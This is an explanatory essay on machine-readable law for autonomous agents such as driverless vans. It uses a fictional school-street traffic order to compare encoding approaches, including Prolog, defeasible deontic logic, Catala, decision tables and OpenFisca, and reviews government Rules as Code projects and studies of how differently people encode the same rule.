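# Machine-readable law for autonomous agents that cannot observe the rules they must obey

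## Why an agent cannot see most of the law it must obey

Machine-readable law means legal rules published as marked-up text, data or code that software can process. Researchers were turning statutes into computer programs by the 1980s, and governments have since taken up the idea, mostly to help people, for example by letting a ratepayer find out what rebate is due without reading the Act. A more recent use is for autonomous agents, which are machines or programs that choose and take actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones and software that places orders for a company. All of them act where laws apply, but much of that law cannot be detected by camera or radar, or from the messages they receive.

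The law binds the people and companies behind a machine rather than the machine, but the machine's own conduct still matters. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who staffs a new company with AI agents and then leaves them to run it. Whoever ends up liable, agents that act in the world "will behaviorally either comply with or violate law". O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that designers should build advanced agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the person the agent works for, as *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises. Their argument draws on the law of agency, which has always assumed that a human agent keeps an independent duty to obey the law, since otherwise employers could profit by harming others through their staff. But an agent can refuse an illegal act only if it can tell that the act is illegal.

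Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a softer standard. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test only if it can travel "safely and legally", and legal travel means travel "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". Once a vehicle is authorised, however, a single infraction gives the minister grounds to vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's consent.

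The law an agent must obey also depends on where it is. *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy* (Constant, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a manufacturer that sells self-driving cars in France, Australia and the United States. Writing each country's rules into the car before it ships would take an enormous amount of work and would not scale. The paper instead proposes that cars load the local law on arrival, which requires that law to be available in a form a car can load.

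### Three forms of machine-readable law

The simplest form of machine-readable law is marked-up text. An editor tags each part of a statute without changing its words, so that software can find a given section or follow a reference to another Act. Akoma Ntoso, a widely used set of such tags, began in 2004 as a United Nations project for African parliaments. Britain's National Archives converted the country's legislation into it in 2014. The tags show where a rule begins and ends, but software needs more than tags to work out whether a particular van is about to break it.

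Data about where and when a rule applies are more useful to a vehicle. Local authorities in Britain restrict traffic through traffic regulation orders, which are legal documents, usually on paper, that cover anything from a speed limit to a street party. The Department for Transport now runs a central store of digital versions, which anyone can query for free. Its guidance, *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025), describes each digital version as an extract from the legal order and not a legal document itself, so the order prevails if the two differ.

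Executable code goes a step beyond both, because a program can take in the facts of a case and return an answer. An encoded rule is a legal provision rewritten so that a computer can apply it to given facts. Rules as Code is the practice, mostly in governments, of writing or publishing rules this way alongside the ordinary text. The OECD's *Cracking the Code* traces it to trials in France, whose government developed the open-source platform OpenFisca, and in New Zealand, where a team that included legislative drafters, policy specialists and software developers spent three weeks in 2018 trying to code the Rates Rebate Act and the Holidays Act. One result was a calculator that works out the rebate due to a low-income household and then guides the applicant through the claim. People who use such a calculator enter the facts themselves, but a van has nobody to enter them.

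### The Mill Lane order

Suppose a council makes the following order for a street with a school in it:

> No motor vehicle shall enter Mill Lane between 08:15 and 09:15 on a school day, except for access to premises or as directed by a constable.

In a fictional example, a driverless delivery van arrives at the entrance to Mill Lane at 08:40 on a weekday. The lane has a restriction, but the sign that should show it is missing.

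Real orders are structured in much the same way. One for Shakespeare Street in Nottingham, which the High Court set out in *Nottingham City Council, R (on the application of) v Bus Lane Adjudicator* (2017), closes a stretch of road to most traffic at all hours. It exempts vehicles with a permit to load between 7 pm and 7 am, and anyone with permission from a uniformed constable.

The van can apply two parts of the Mill Lane order without help, because it has a clock and is a motor vehicle. Nearly everything else in the order is unobservable. A rule is unobservable when the agent's own sensors and inputs do not reveal the rule's content, the area where it applies or the facts that trigger it. The cause and the remedy differ from phrase to phrase.

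### Four reasons a rule stays out of sight

Without the sign, nothing on Mill Lane shows the restriction, its hours or where it begins. Signs can also become hidden. A September 2026 headline on LocalGov's *Roads* page concerned a warning from the RAC, a motoring organisation, that overgrown gardens were blocking them. *The Local Authorities' Traffic Orders (Procedure) (England and Wales) Regulations 1996* require a council to put up signs for its orders, but not for the statutory bans on double parking and on parking across a dropped kerb in special enforcement areas, so drivers there have to know about those bans already. Similarly, nothing in the air marks the boundary of a restricted zone for an approaching drone.

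"School day" is hidden for another reason. It is a status fact, which exists because an institution has decided or recorded it. The van's cameras might pick up children in uniform, but that is only a hint, and a holiday club can fill the same pavement in August. The school or the council records the school days in a calendar. Whether a permit is valid is also a status fact. A lorry whose Nottingham permit ran out yesterday looks exactly like one whose permit is valid. Even the van's right to drive itself is a status fact. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, an authorisation takes effect on its entry in a public register, and a suspension can take effect, without anything changing on the road, as soon as the minister issues notice of it to the company responsible.

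An agent may also fail to follow a rule that applies "as directed by a constable", even when the constable is standing in the road, because its sensors, or the software that processes their readings, can miss a physical fact in plain view. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, described construction-zone failures in a recall report that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, published in 2026. In one event on 11 April and five on 19 April, its cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The report attributes the May events to one or both of two causes: the driving system wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or it failed to recognise the construction zone. Some of the seven cars may therefore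 have detected the closure but responded wrongly, which would be a fault in decision-making rather than perception.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, having found that its driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, also mentions a viral clip of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the cars behind them. That is close to Mill Lane's constable. Published data might have helped in Phoenix, where road crews had planned the closures in advance. No register is going to list a constable's raised hand. (Whether the figure in the yellow jacket is a constable at all is a status fact again.)

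The remaining term, "access to premises", surely covers a resident driving home, but it is less clear whether it covers a van that stops for forty seconds to leave a parcel on a doorstep. The council may think it does and a tribunal may later disagree, so the scope of the exception is unsettled until somebody rules on it. Lawyers call this uncertainty about what words cover "open texture", and it is common in traffic law. In a judgment published by The National Archives, a driver argued that he had not made a forbidden U-turn, because he had stopped and reversed, which made it a three-point turn. The adjudicator decided that the order's wording was wide enough to include what he did, and also relied on a tribunal panel's decision of July 2011.

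Specialists can misjudge such questions too. As the High Court recounted in the Nottingham case, the Chief Bus Lane Adjudicator decided that part of Oxford's High Street, closed by day to everything except buses and exempt vehicles, was not a bus lane in the statutory sense. The county council challenged that decision in court in 2010 and won. Until the court ruled, a better camera or a fuller register would not have helped a driver, because there was no authoritative answer yet.

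### How people manage, and why publication matters

People cannot see most law either. Hardly any drivers have read the traffic regulation orders for the streets they take to work. The Department for Transport's *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* summarises research from 2018 which found that data on the orders was slow to obtain and had no standard format or central point of reference, so companies had to collect it by hand. Councils do announce the orders they make. Swindon Borough Council says on its *Traffic Regulation Orders* page that it will publish a notice in the local press and let anyone view a copy of the sealed order for six weeks, though probably few motorists look.

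Human drivers rely on general rules they once learned for a test, and on signs for the rest. Driving software mostly lacks even the general rules. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes many violations by automated vehicles to how developers train them. The models learn driving behaviour from data, with no counterpart to the knowledge exam that a human has to pass. For harder questions, people pay for advice. The OECD likens lawyers and software developers to "modems" because they turn rules into a form that others can use. A driver at the end of Mill Lane can also ask a parent whether the school is open.

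The law also makes some allowance for how little people can see. Under the 1996 Regulations, a council must place signs before a traffic order comes into force and maintain them while it lasts, and British courts have treated notice as a condition of enforcing the order. In Macleod v Hamilton, a Scottish case of 1965, Lord Clyde held that there was no offence without the signs, and that any other position would be "anomalous and absurd". London Tribunals' decision in *BURROWS* gives the facts of James v Cavey, decided two years later. A motorist had parked in Brighton at six in the morning, on a side of the street where a restriction began at nine, and the council altered the signs to make this clear only after he had left. The High Court allowed his appeal against conviction. The Court of Appeal restated in 2011 that a traffic order is enforceable only if road users have adequate notice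 of it. Most statutes have no such protection, and ignorance of them is generally no excuse.

A human driver who enters Mill Lane past the missing sign therefore has a good defence. The van's position is less clear. If its software relies on signs alone, the van will enter when the street is full of children, perhaps without committing any infraction. If its software reads a digital record of the order, the operator has had notice of a restriction that a driver on the spot could not have discovered. None of these judgments dealt with notice of that kind, but an operator would be wise to obey the record anyway.

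Parliament has made a start on supplying such records. Section 93 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets ministers require authorities to provide information about their traffic orders, if this will help automated vehicles, or driving equipment in other vehicles, receive or act on it. The section came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. But authorities have no duty under the section until ministers make regulations, and it does not relieve them of putting up signs.

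### From the order to the van

For the van to act correctly at 08:40, someone first has to encode the order, turning its one sentence into conditions and exceptions that a computer can apply, without changing what it requires. The council has to publish the encoded order early enough for the van to receive it before entering the lane. Then the van or its operator has to establish the facts the order depends on, such as those about the school calendar and the constable.

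Research on encoding can leave out that third step. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which models rules from the UK Highway Code in logic for both human and automated drivers, assumes that the sensor readings are correct and works out what follows from them. That is a fair way to test the rules, but on Mill Lane it would mean assuming that the agent already knows about the school day and the constable.

Somebody also has to interpret "access to premises", and the interpreter need not be software. The last step is deciding whether to go in, wait, take another road or call a person. The outcome may then depend on an official's discretion, a power to choose among several lawful outcomes, as when a constable waves one van through and stops the next.

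## How a legal provision is turned into executable rules

Encoding a statute is slow, even for experts. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) introduced Catala, a programming language for statutes, and tried it on section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which lets people sell their home without paying tax on the profit. In four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers, they got through about 15% of the section.

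An encoder begins by splitting the provision into conditions and effects. The effect of section 121(a) is that the profit from a home sale stays out of the seller's taxable income. The conditions are that the seller owned the property, and used it as a main home, for at least two of the five years before the sale. Subsection (b) caps the untaxed profit at $250,000. A later paragraph raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and another cancels the whole exclusion for anyone who has used it in the previous two years. An encoder who stopped reading after (a) would wrongly exclude all of a $1 million profit.

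The encoder next defines the terms, which raises questions that the provision's wording leaves open. One is whether "two years" means 730 days or two calendar years. It means 730 days, because a tax regulation fixes the year at 365. Another is whether the two years of ownership must be the same two years as those of residence. They need not be, and the encoders made this explicit by recording two separate lists of periods. The Mill Lane order is also easy to misread. It forbids vehicles to enter between 08:15 and 09:15, so a van that drove in at 08:14 and is still unloading at 08:30 has not broken it.

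The encoder then has to put the exceptions in order. Programmers usually write the most specific case first and finish with a catch-all, but statutes give the general rule first and the exceptions afterwards, sometimes many pages later. The code therefore has to record which provision prevails when two apply.

Finally, the encoder runs test cases for which a lawyer has worked out the right answers. Merigoux and colleagues learned from interviews that tight budgets in French agencies limit the number and quality of the cases lawyers write. New Zealand's 2018 team followed a comparable sequence. According to the news site Apolitical, it first set out each Act as a chain of logical steps, then rewrote it as readable legislation, and then produced software.

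### The British Nationality Act as a program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the best-known early attempt, which did not follow these steps in order. In the summer of 1983, Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into around 500 rules without expert legal help. By December, a self-contained part of about 150 rules ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

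The rules were in a form of logic that underlies the programming language Prolog. Each has one conclusion and any number of conditions: A if B and C and so on. The opening section of the Act became, roughly:

> x is a British citizen if x was born in the UK, and the birth was on or after the day the Act came into force, and x had a parent who was then a British citizen or settled in the UK.

To answer a question, the program works backwards from the conclusion. It looks for a rule that would establish that Peter is a citizen, then tries to establish each of that rule's conditions from other rules or stored data. If it has neither for a condition, it prompts the user for the information.

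Later sections repeatedly required changes to rules that had already been written. Subsection 1(3) depends on whether a person already has citizenship under 1(1) or 1(2), so every conclusion had to include the number of the provision that supported it. Section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry, so "z is a parent of x" had to become "z is a parent of x on a given date" wherever it appeared. Sergot and colleagues thought that trial and error was unavoidable when turning existing legislation into rules.

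"The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" handles exceptions with negation as failure, which means the program treats a statement as false if every attempt to prove it fails. Section 11(1) of the Act makes certain people citizens, subject to the exceptions in 11(2). The paper names these exceptions "prevented by 11.2" and adds "not prevented by 11.2" to the conditions of the general rule. The program therefore assumes that no exception applies unless it can prove that one does, which is how people usually read exceptions too.

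Treating whatever the program cannot prove as false gave the wrong answer for abandoned babies. The Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK was born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". So the encoders wanted a rule that makes the baby a citizen unless it was not born to a qualifying parent. But when nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot prove that either one qualifies, so it concludes that neither does. It then treats the contrary as shown and denies the baby the citizenship that the Act was meant to give. The encoders got around this by rewriting the negative condition as a positive one, which is met only if both parents are identified and both fail the test, and by having the program ask the user about the parents' status.

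Working through the case also exposed a gap in the Act. If the parents turn up later and neither of them qualified, the baby loses citizenship under the logic, an outcome the drafters had made no provision for.

Negation as failure turns "if" into "only if", even when the legislature did not intend it. In *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (1989), Kowalski proposed that an encoder should declare when a definition is complete, and that the program should infer "not" from a lack of proof only for terms whose definitions are declared complete. Section 37(4) of the Nationality Act is such a declaration, because it rules out any route to the statuses it covers other than those in the Act.

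Kowalski's proposal works fairly well for an agent on the road. If the council declares that its calendar lists every school day of the year, the van can safely treat any missing date as a day without school. But the van has no such list of the constables who might be in Mill Lane, so it can't assume that none is there just because it has no record of one.

Grimmelmann (2022), in *Programming Languages and Law*, gives another reason why lawyers and logicians moved on from Prolog. In classical logic, a proved conclusion stays proved whatever else turns out to be true, but many legal conclusions no longer hold once an exception is found. Expressing such exceptions in Prolog can take clumsy workarounds. The criticism is slightly unfair to the Nationality Act program, because negation as failure lets a new fact overturn an old conclusion. However, the encoder has to write "not prevented by" into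 each general rule by hand.

### Mill Lane in defeasible deontic logic

Later systems make exceptions part of the logic. The conclusion of a defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule, such as an exception, overrides it. Deontic logic deals with what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. In *Traffic Rule Formalization for Autonomous Vehicle* (2023), Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues combined defeasible rules with deontic logic to encode a Queensland overtaking rule for automated vehicles. The same method works for Mill Lane.

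The version below uses Turnip, a programming language for this logic that *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. Turnip requires every term to be defined before a rule can use it. An "atom" is a statement that is either true or false. [F] means forbidden, [P] permitted and [O] obligatory, and >> means that the rule on its left overrides the rule on its right.

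```
Atom motorVehicle    "the agent is a motor vehicle"
Atom restrictedHours "the time is between 08:15 and 09:15"
Atom schoolDay       "today is a school day"
Atom access          "the entry is for access to premises *"
Atom directedIn      "a constable is directing the agent in"
Atom enter           "the agent enters Mill Lane"
```

ban:       motorVehicle & restrictedHours & schoolDay => [F] enter
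premises:  access     => [P] enter
constable: directedIn => [P] enter

premises  >> ban
constable >> ban
```

The asterisk follows a convention of Witt and colleagues, who use it to flag terms that need human interpretation.

Suppose the van arrives at 08:40 on a school day to use the lane as a short cut. Its inputs are *motorVehicle*, *restrictedHours* and *schoolDay*. All the conditions of *ban* hold, so the rule applies. The reasoner then looks for counterarguments, meaning rules with a conflicting conclusion. It finds *premises* and *constable*, but nothing establishes their conditions, so neither applies and the van may not enter.

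Now suppose that a constable is also waving traffic through and the van has recognised the gesture. This adds the input *directedIn*. Both *ban* and *constable* apply, and they conflict, but the last line of the code ranks *constable* higher, so the van may enter. Without that line the logic would yield no conclusion, because it does not choose between conflicting rules of equal rank.

Missing facts have different effects in different parts of the code. If the van overlooks the constable, it stays out of a street it could have entered and loses a few minutes. If it has no school calendar, the atom *schoolDay* is never established, so *ban* never applies and no prohibition follows. The van then drives into a street full of children, even though its legal reasoning contains no error. An operator could sensibly add a rule that keeps the van out whenever the calendar is unavailable, but the code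 should label that rule as company policy because it is not part of the order.

The encoding above turns each exception into a permission, but the order arguably only lifts its own ban and doesn't affect any other. If the water company closes Mill Lane the next day to repair a main, a resident's "permission" to enter could conflict with the closure. A careful encoder might instead use a defeater, a third kind of rule in the logic, which blocks a conclusion without establishing the opposite one.

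The order contains nothing about obeying a constable who waves the van back. That duty comes from section 35 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, so the encoder would have to add it and rank it above *premises*. Otherwise, the van could treat having a parcel for number 12 as a reason to drive past the constable.

The logic can also express duties that arise after a breach. Suppose the council amended the order so that a vehicle which has entered unlawfully must leave by the shortest route. The conclusion of *ban* then becomes a chain, which Witt and colleagues write with the sign ⊙:

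> [O] (not enter ⊙ leave by the shortest route)

The van's first duty is to stay out. If it breaks that duty, a second duty, to leave, comes into force and compensates for the breach. The van needs this second duty because it may misread a calendar and enter unlawfully, whereas a benefits calculator has no use for instructions about what to do after breaking the law.

### Catala, decision tables and formulas

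Catala handles exceptions with a tree. At the root is a base case and the branches are its exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own. Merigoux and colleagues write one level of the tree as

> ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | c :- d⟩

where e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions, c is the condition of the base case and d is its result. The program evaluates the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, it gives the answer. If none applies and c is true, the answer is d. If none applies and c is false, there is no answer at this level. If two or more apply, the program stops with an error.

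In section 121, the base case sets the cap at $250,000, and the rule for couples is an exception that raises it to $500,000. A couple who meet its conditions and make a profit of $400,000 therefore pay no tax on it. If the encoder forgot to label the rule for couples as an exception, both caps would apply with nothing to rank them, and the program would halt instead of picking one. Merigoux and colleagues take such a clash to mean that either the programmer has made a mistake or the law itself has a fatal flaw.

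On Mill Lane, a resident who is on the way home and is also waved in by a constable meets both exceptions. Under the 2021 definition of Catala, the language's strictness would make the program stop with an error, even though both exceptions give the same answer. Defeasible deontic logic handles this case because it lets two rules support the same conclusion. In Catala, the encoder would avoid the error by joining the exceptions with an "or".

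Catala also halts if it needs an input that nobody has supplied. This works well in an office, where a clerk can find the missing fact, but an autonomous van that is already signalling a left turn can't wait and needs a fallback. The introductory book to Catala urges readers to be wary of automating anything beyond taxes and social benefits.

Merigoux and colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the step in which Catala's compiler turns exceptions into ordinary code. This removes one source of error, but if someone misreads the statute when writing the rules, the compiler will faithfully translate the misreading.

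Older and simpler tools are still in wide use. A decision table lists combinations of facts with the outcome for each:

| Motor vehicle, restricted hours, school day | Access to premises | Constable directs it in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not all true | Either | Either | No ban under this order |
| All true | No | No | May not enter |
| All true | Yes | Either | May enter |
| All true | No | Yes | May enter |

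Anyone at the council could check a decision table in a minute. But exceptions become extra rows, and their connection with the general rule is lost. A missing fact matches no row unless the table's writer adds one for "unknown". Sergot and colleagues noted that such tables are easy to program, even in old languages like Cobol, but answer only the questions their writers had in mind.

OpenFisca, the French platform, uses formulas written in Python. Each formula calculates one quantity, such as a household's monthly benefit, from other quantities. Programmers write exceptions as ordinary if-then branches, so the structure doesn't show when one is missing. An input that nobody fills in normally defaults to zero or false. This is often harmless for a benefit claim, since a household that lists no children probably has none, but on Mill Lane every day would count as a holiday.

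### Keeping the code next to the text

Researchers call it isomorphism when each piece of code matches one piece of legal text. Sergot and colleagues wanted their program to resemble the Act because this gave them more confidence in its accuracy and made it easier to update. Catala programs go further by including the statute itself, with each paragraph of law followed immediately by its translation into code, so a lawyer can review the two side by side.

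In the French administrations that Merigoux and colleagues studied, the legal department writes a long description of what the statute requires, and the programmers work from that description, often without consulting the statute itself. When the description is ambiguous, the programmers spend hours on the phone with the lawyers.

The benefit shows when the law changes. If the council extends the Mill Lane restriction to 09:30, the encoder edits the definition of *restrictedHours*. If it exempts blue-badge holders, the encoder adds one rule and one line of priority, and leaves the rest alone. A programmer might instead have squeezed the whole order into a single rule:

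```
motorVehicle & restrictedHours & schoolDay & ~access & ~directedIn => [F] enter
```

The sign ~ means "not". This shorter version resembles the original order but behaves differently. The logic requires proof of every condition, including the negative ones, so the ban would now apply only if the van could prove that no constable was directing it in. A van with a dirty camera could not prove this, so the ban would not apply to it.

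Matching the rules closely to the text of the law has limits. Some provisions of the Nationality Act cover a person who would have become a citizen "but for his having died". The drafters used the phrase to avoid spelling out a second set of conditions, but the encoders had to spell them out, which took many rules. The change to "parent" also spread through the program even though the rules resembled the text. Sergot and colleagues found that once there were hundreds of rules, whether an amendment was easy to make was largely a matter of luck.

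Upkeep remains a problem forty years later. Hamish Fraser, a developer who worked on New Zealand's programme, said in Law School Policy Review's *LSPR’s Panel Discussion on ‘Rules as Code’* (2025) that linking code to its source is harder than it sounds. Many rulebooks change every year, and new judgments alter what the unchanged parts mean. Fraser has since turned to the way governments publish legislation, because a link needs something stable to point to.

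### What governments have built

Besides the rebate calculator, New Zealand's 2018 trial led to a planning tool that shows parents and carers what financial help they can get. The team also learned how much a law's original drafting can hinder encoding. Residents of retirement villages can claim the rates rebate too, but through different people and with different information. Pia Andrews, a member of the team, told Apolitical that laws around the world block digital services by requiring a signature, a witness or delivery by post. The OECD reports that the team concluded rules are hard to encode if nobody considered encoding when making the policy.

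A later New Zealand project encoded the reporting duties of drinking-water suppliers. Fraser told the panel that these rules contradicted each other in numerous places, so people had to decide what was meant, even though the rules were prescriptive and full of calculations and should have been easy to encode. The team produced a model of the rules and a record of every interpretive decision it made. The record may be more valuable than the model, since it shows the regulator exactly which passages to repair.

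The French state has run encoded law for decades. Its tax authority calculates income tax with a program that has 80,000 lines in the authority's own language, which dates from 1990, and 6,000 in C. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2021) reports that the program has become increasingly hard to maintain and that staff rely on workarounds to fit in new tax law. Researchers had to reverse-engineer it to find out how it worked.

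French housing benefit illustrates the scale and complexity that such programs must handle. In slides from a talk, Merigoux (2022) lists more than 5.5 million recipients, about €18 billion a year, six modes of calculation and 80 pages of official calculation rules. The family benefits fund, CNAF, calculates the benefit in a system called CRISTAL.

Unlike these production systems, OpenFisca powers public simulators, which tell people what they may be entitled to. France also has a tool called LexImpact for estimating the effects of a reform before it passes. Merigoux and colleagues encoded the whole family benefits calculation in Catala, from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders, in about 1,500 lines including the legal text. They compared the results with the government's own simulator and found no difference. But the simulator had no option for a child in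 the care of social services, so they read its 365 lines of OpenFisca source code and found that it wrongly applied an income cap to families with one child in overseas territories, whom article L755-12 exempts. OpenFisca corrected the mistake after they reported it.

Catala has not replaced any of the old systems. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) mentions two proofs of concept, one with the family benefits fund and one with the tax authority.

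Denmark has concentrated on drafting. Since July 2018 its ministries have had to assess whether each new bill is simple and clear enough for digital administration. This improves the text that officials later automate but does not produce public code. New South Wales published one regulation, the Community Gaming Regulation 2020, as both text and code. Charities and clubs use the code through an online questionnaire that shows them which rules apply to a raffle or a bingo night.

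Hesse (2026) reports in *Gesetze als Programmcode* that Germany's conference of federal and state digital ministers has approved a larger trial, called "Law as Code". It should begin in early 2027, last three years and include municipalities. Officials will model rules while a law is still being prepared, possibly as visual decision trees, and will leave cases that involve discretion to people. Thuringia, which designed the trial with the federal digital ministry, has been testing rule-based checks of building applications since October 2025. The ministry says the software has successfully checked several dozen applications. That is a small number, and it does not show how often a human official would have disagreed with the software.

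Encoding has exposed faults in the law often enough to be worth doing for that reason alone. Matthew Waddington, who drafts legislation in Jersey, gave the panel another example from a British Act on antisocial behaviour, which sets conditions for issuing a notice against someone and then lists grounds of appeal that do not match those conditions. Anyone who wrote out the two lists as rules would notice the mismatch. When Sergot and colleagues showed their program to Home Office officials who had worked on the Nationality Act, the officials said the method could help with drafting.

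### The case for one official version

At present every bank, employer and software company that has to follow a rule makes its own translation of it. The OECD argues that this multiplies the work and the errors, and that governments should publish one official coded version for everyone to use. It expects more consistent decisions and less dependence on expensive experts. It also admits that most projects are experiments that nobody has scaled up, and that governments may apply the method where it does not belong. (Whether such a version would bind a court is a separate matter, and so far it generally would not.)

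The encoding of French family benefits supports the complaint about duplication. The rules have been encoded in CNAF's production system, in OpenFisca and in Catala, so three teams had to read the same articles. The waste would be worse for traffic orders, because every maker of automated vehicles would have to encode the rules for every street. Guido Governatori, one of the designers of defeasible deontic logic, told the panel that encoding is worthwhile for rules that people use thousands of times a day, and gave traffic rules as the example.

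Even enthusiasts disagree about how much of the law to encode. Governatori and Tom Barraclough, a legal researcher who worked with Fraser, would encode small areas where there is a clear benefit. Waddington would encode every new law, but only its logical structure, and would leave undefined words for people to interpret. Waddington's approach would cover more law for agents. A van could load the structure of any new order and identify from the start which terms it still had to resolve.

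Choosing a common rule language was once a serious obstacle but is now less of one. Colpaert (2026), in *About rule languages and interoperability*, describes how Robert Kowalski and Miguel Calejo translated example programs from twenty-one rule systems into Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can run, and checked each translation against the original system or an independent reference. Colpaert thinks the harder part is organisational, because somebody in the administration has to take responsibility for an interpretation that is currently spread among policy officers, lawyers and programmers.

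The Dutch Digital Service proposes that an agency publish its interpretation of a statute, article by article, as a specification that a computer can run, and then use that same specification to decide real cases. Anyone who received a decision could check it by running the specification again. This would improve on the OECD's scheme in one respect, because a coded version that the government publishes but does not use can diverge from practice without anyone noticing.

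Evidence that any of this would help an autonomous agent is still indirect, because people supply the facts in these programmes. With an official encoding of the Mill Lane order, manufacturers would not each have to translate it into executable rules, but the van would still need the calendar.

A single version also means that everyone shares its mistakes. If the council's encoder left out the exception for constables, every van that loaded the code would refuse to follow a constable's hand signal. The error in OpenFisca was discovered because a second team had independently encoded the same articles. A government that wants one official version would do well to commission two and compare them before publishing either.

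## What happens when people translate the same law into code

Two people who encode the same rule will probably write programs that behave differently, even if the rule is as simple as a speed limit. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement for a single commute. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the programmers as third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. They received speed readings from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a realistic, hand-made file of speed limits. Each had two weeks to write a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets.

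The researchers divided the students into three groups. One had to implement "the letter of the law". Another received a written specification and heard it explained aloud. A computer scientist and an attorney had checked the specification for accuracy. Ars Technica's sentence about the third group is garbled, so it is unclear whether those students had the specification too.

The drive lasted about an hour. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Yet the programmers all had exact figures for the car's speed and the limit.

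Suppose the speed limit is 30 mph and a sensor takes a reading every second. A car does 32 for a minute, drops to 30 for two seconds, then does 32 for another minute. A program that treats every reading above the limit as an offence issues 120 tickets. A program that counts each unbroken run of speeding as one offence issues two, and one that also ignores gaps of a few seconds issues one. A program that allows the same 5 to 10 mph of tolerance as most American police officers issues none.

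A speed limit alone doesn't settle which of these is right, because its drafters did not plan for automated enforcement. They expected an officer with a radar gun, who takes one reading and may let the driver off. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) later argued that such laws carry "implicit assumptions of leniency and discretion". There was a reason for some leniency here, since hills pushed the Prius over the limit even when its cruise control was set exactly at the limit.

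Some of the students who followed the letter of the law wrote programs that issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads policed by their own software. All but one said no, and she would agree if she could exempt herself.

If a van never exceeds the 30 mph limit, it makes no difference whether two minutes at 32 mph count as one offence or 120. The question of tolerance is harder to avoid. A developer who trains the van to drive like the people around it may end up with a whole fleet that breaks the limit by several miles an hour, while one who follows the text will have the slowest vehicles on the road. The text supports the slower van, but designers of automated enforcement sometimes depart from a clear rule on purpose, as *Inside Baseball* (2026) found in a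 study of the system that calls balls and strikes.

Shay and her colleagues recommended that the responsible authority write a specification and test the software rigorously. They also warned against leaving the coding of law to outside contractors, because details that look minor need a decision from someone with the power to make rules.

### Agreement and correctness

People with legal training still encode the same law differently. In late 2020, Witt and colleagues gave three legally trained research assistants parts of Australia's Copyright Act to encode in Turnip, the language used above for the Mill Lane order. In the first week, each worked alone on four exceptions, which allow fair dealing with a work for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. In the second week, they encoded three sections on what copyright consists of, which works have it and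 what infringes it. They had up to seven and a half hours each week.

The main difference between the weeks, apart from the sections, was that before coding in the second week, the three spent two hours online agreeing on a list of key terms, or atoms. They then worked separately again and could consult the list but not change it.

Witt and colleagues measured similarity by counting the terms that two coders shared and dividing by the average number of terms the two had written:

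> similarity = 2 × shared terms ÷ (terms by coder A + terms by coder B)

They applied the same formula to whole rules. A program made the comparison by matching character strings, so it counted two names for one idea as different terms. In the first week, one coder wrote 60 terms and another wrote 106. The two sets had a similarity of 1.26%, or roughly one term in common.

| Average similarity between coders | Week 1 | Week 2 |
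|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Whole rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Whole rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

"Cleaning" means that the researchers standardised capital letters and tenses, removed words such as "the" and repaired rules that would not run. Cleaning alone raised the first week's figure for terms about ninefold, so much of the apparent disagreement came from differences in how people wrote the same terms.

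The rise from 4.27% to 57.64% is less impressive than it looks, because the measure counts shared terms and the coders had just written a shared list of them. They also encoded different sections in the second week, and may have found it easier to choose the same names for those. Witt and colleagues accept that the two weeks are not directly comparable, but note that the change of text makes growing familiarity an unlikely explanation. The figures for whole rules matter more, because rules decide a case. Even with an agreed vocabulary and cleaned-up code, the coders' rules were less than 40% alike.

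Some of the remaining differences were harmless. A coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two, with the same effect. Others were differences in the level of detail. For "research or study", one coder used a single term where another used eight.

But a difference in style can also change the result. Section 31(1)(c) gives the owner of copyright in a literary work, "other than a computer program", an exclusive right over commercial rental of the work in a sound recording. One coder made "not a computer program" a condition of the right. Another wrote a general rule and an exception for computer programs that overrides it. Witt and colleagues regard both as technically sound and the first as more straightforward. But if nobody has established whether the work is a computer program, the first version yields no right and the second yields one, for the same reason that the long and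 short versions of the Mill Lane ban differ when a fact is missing.

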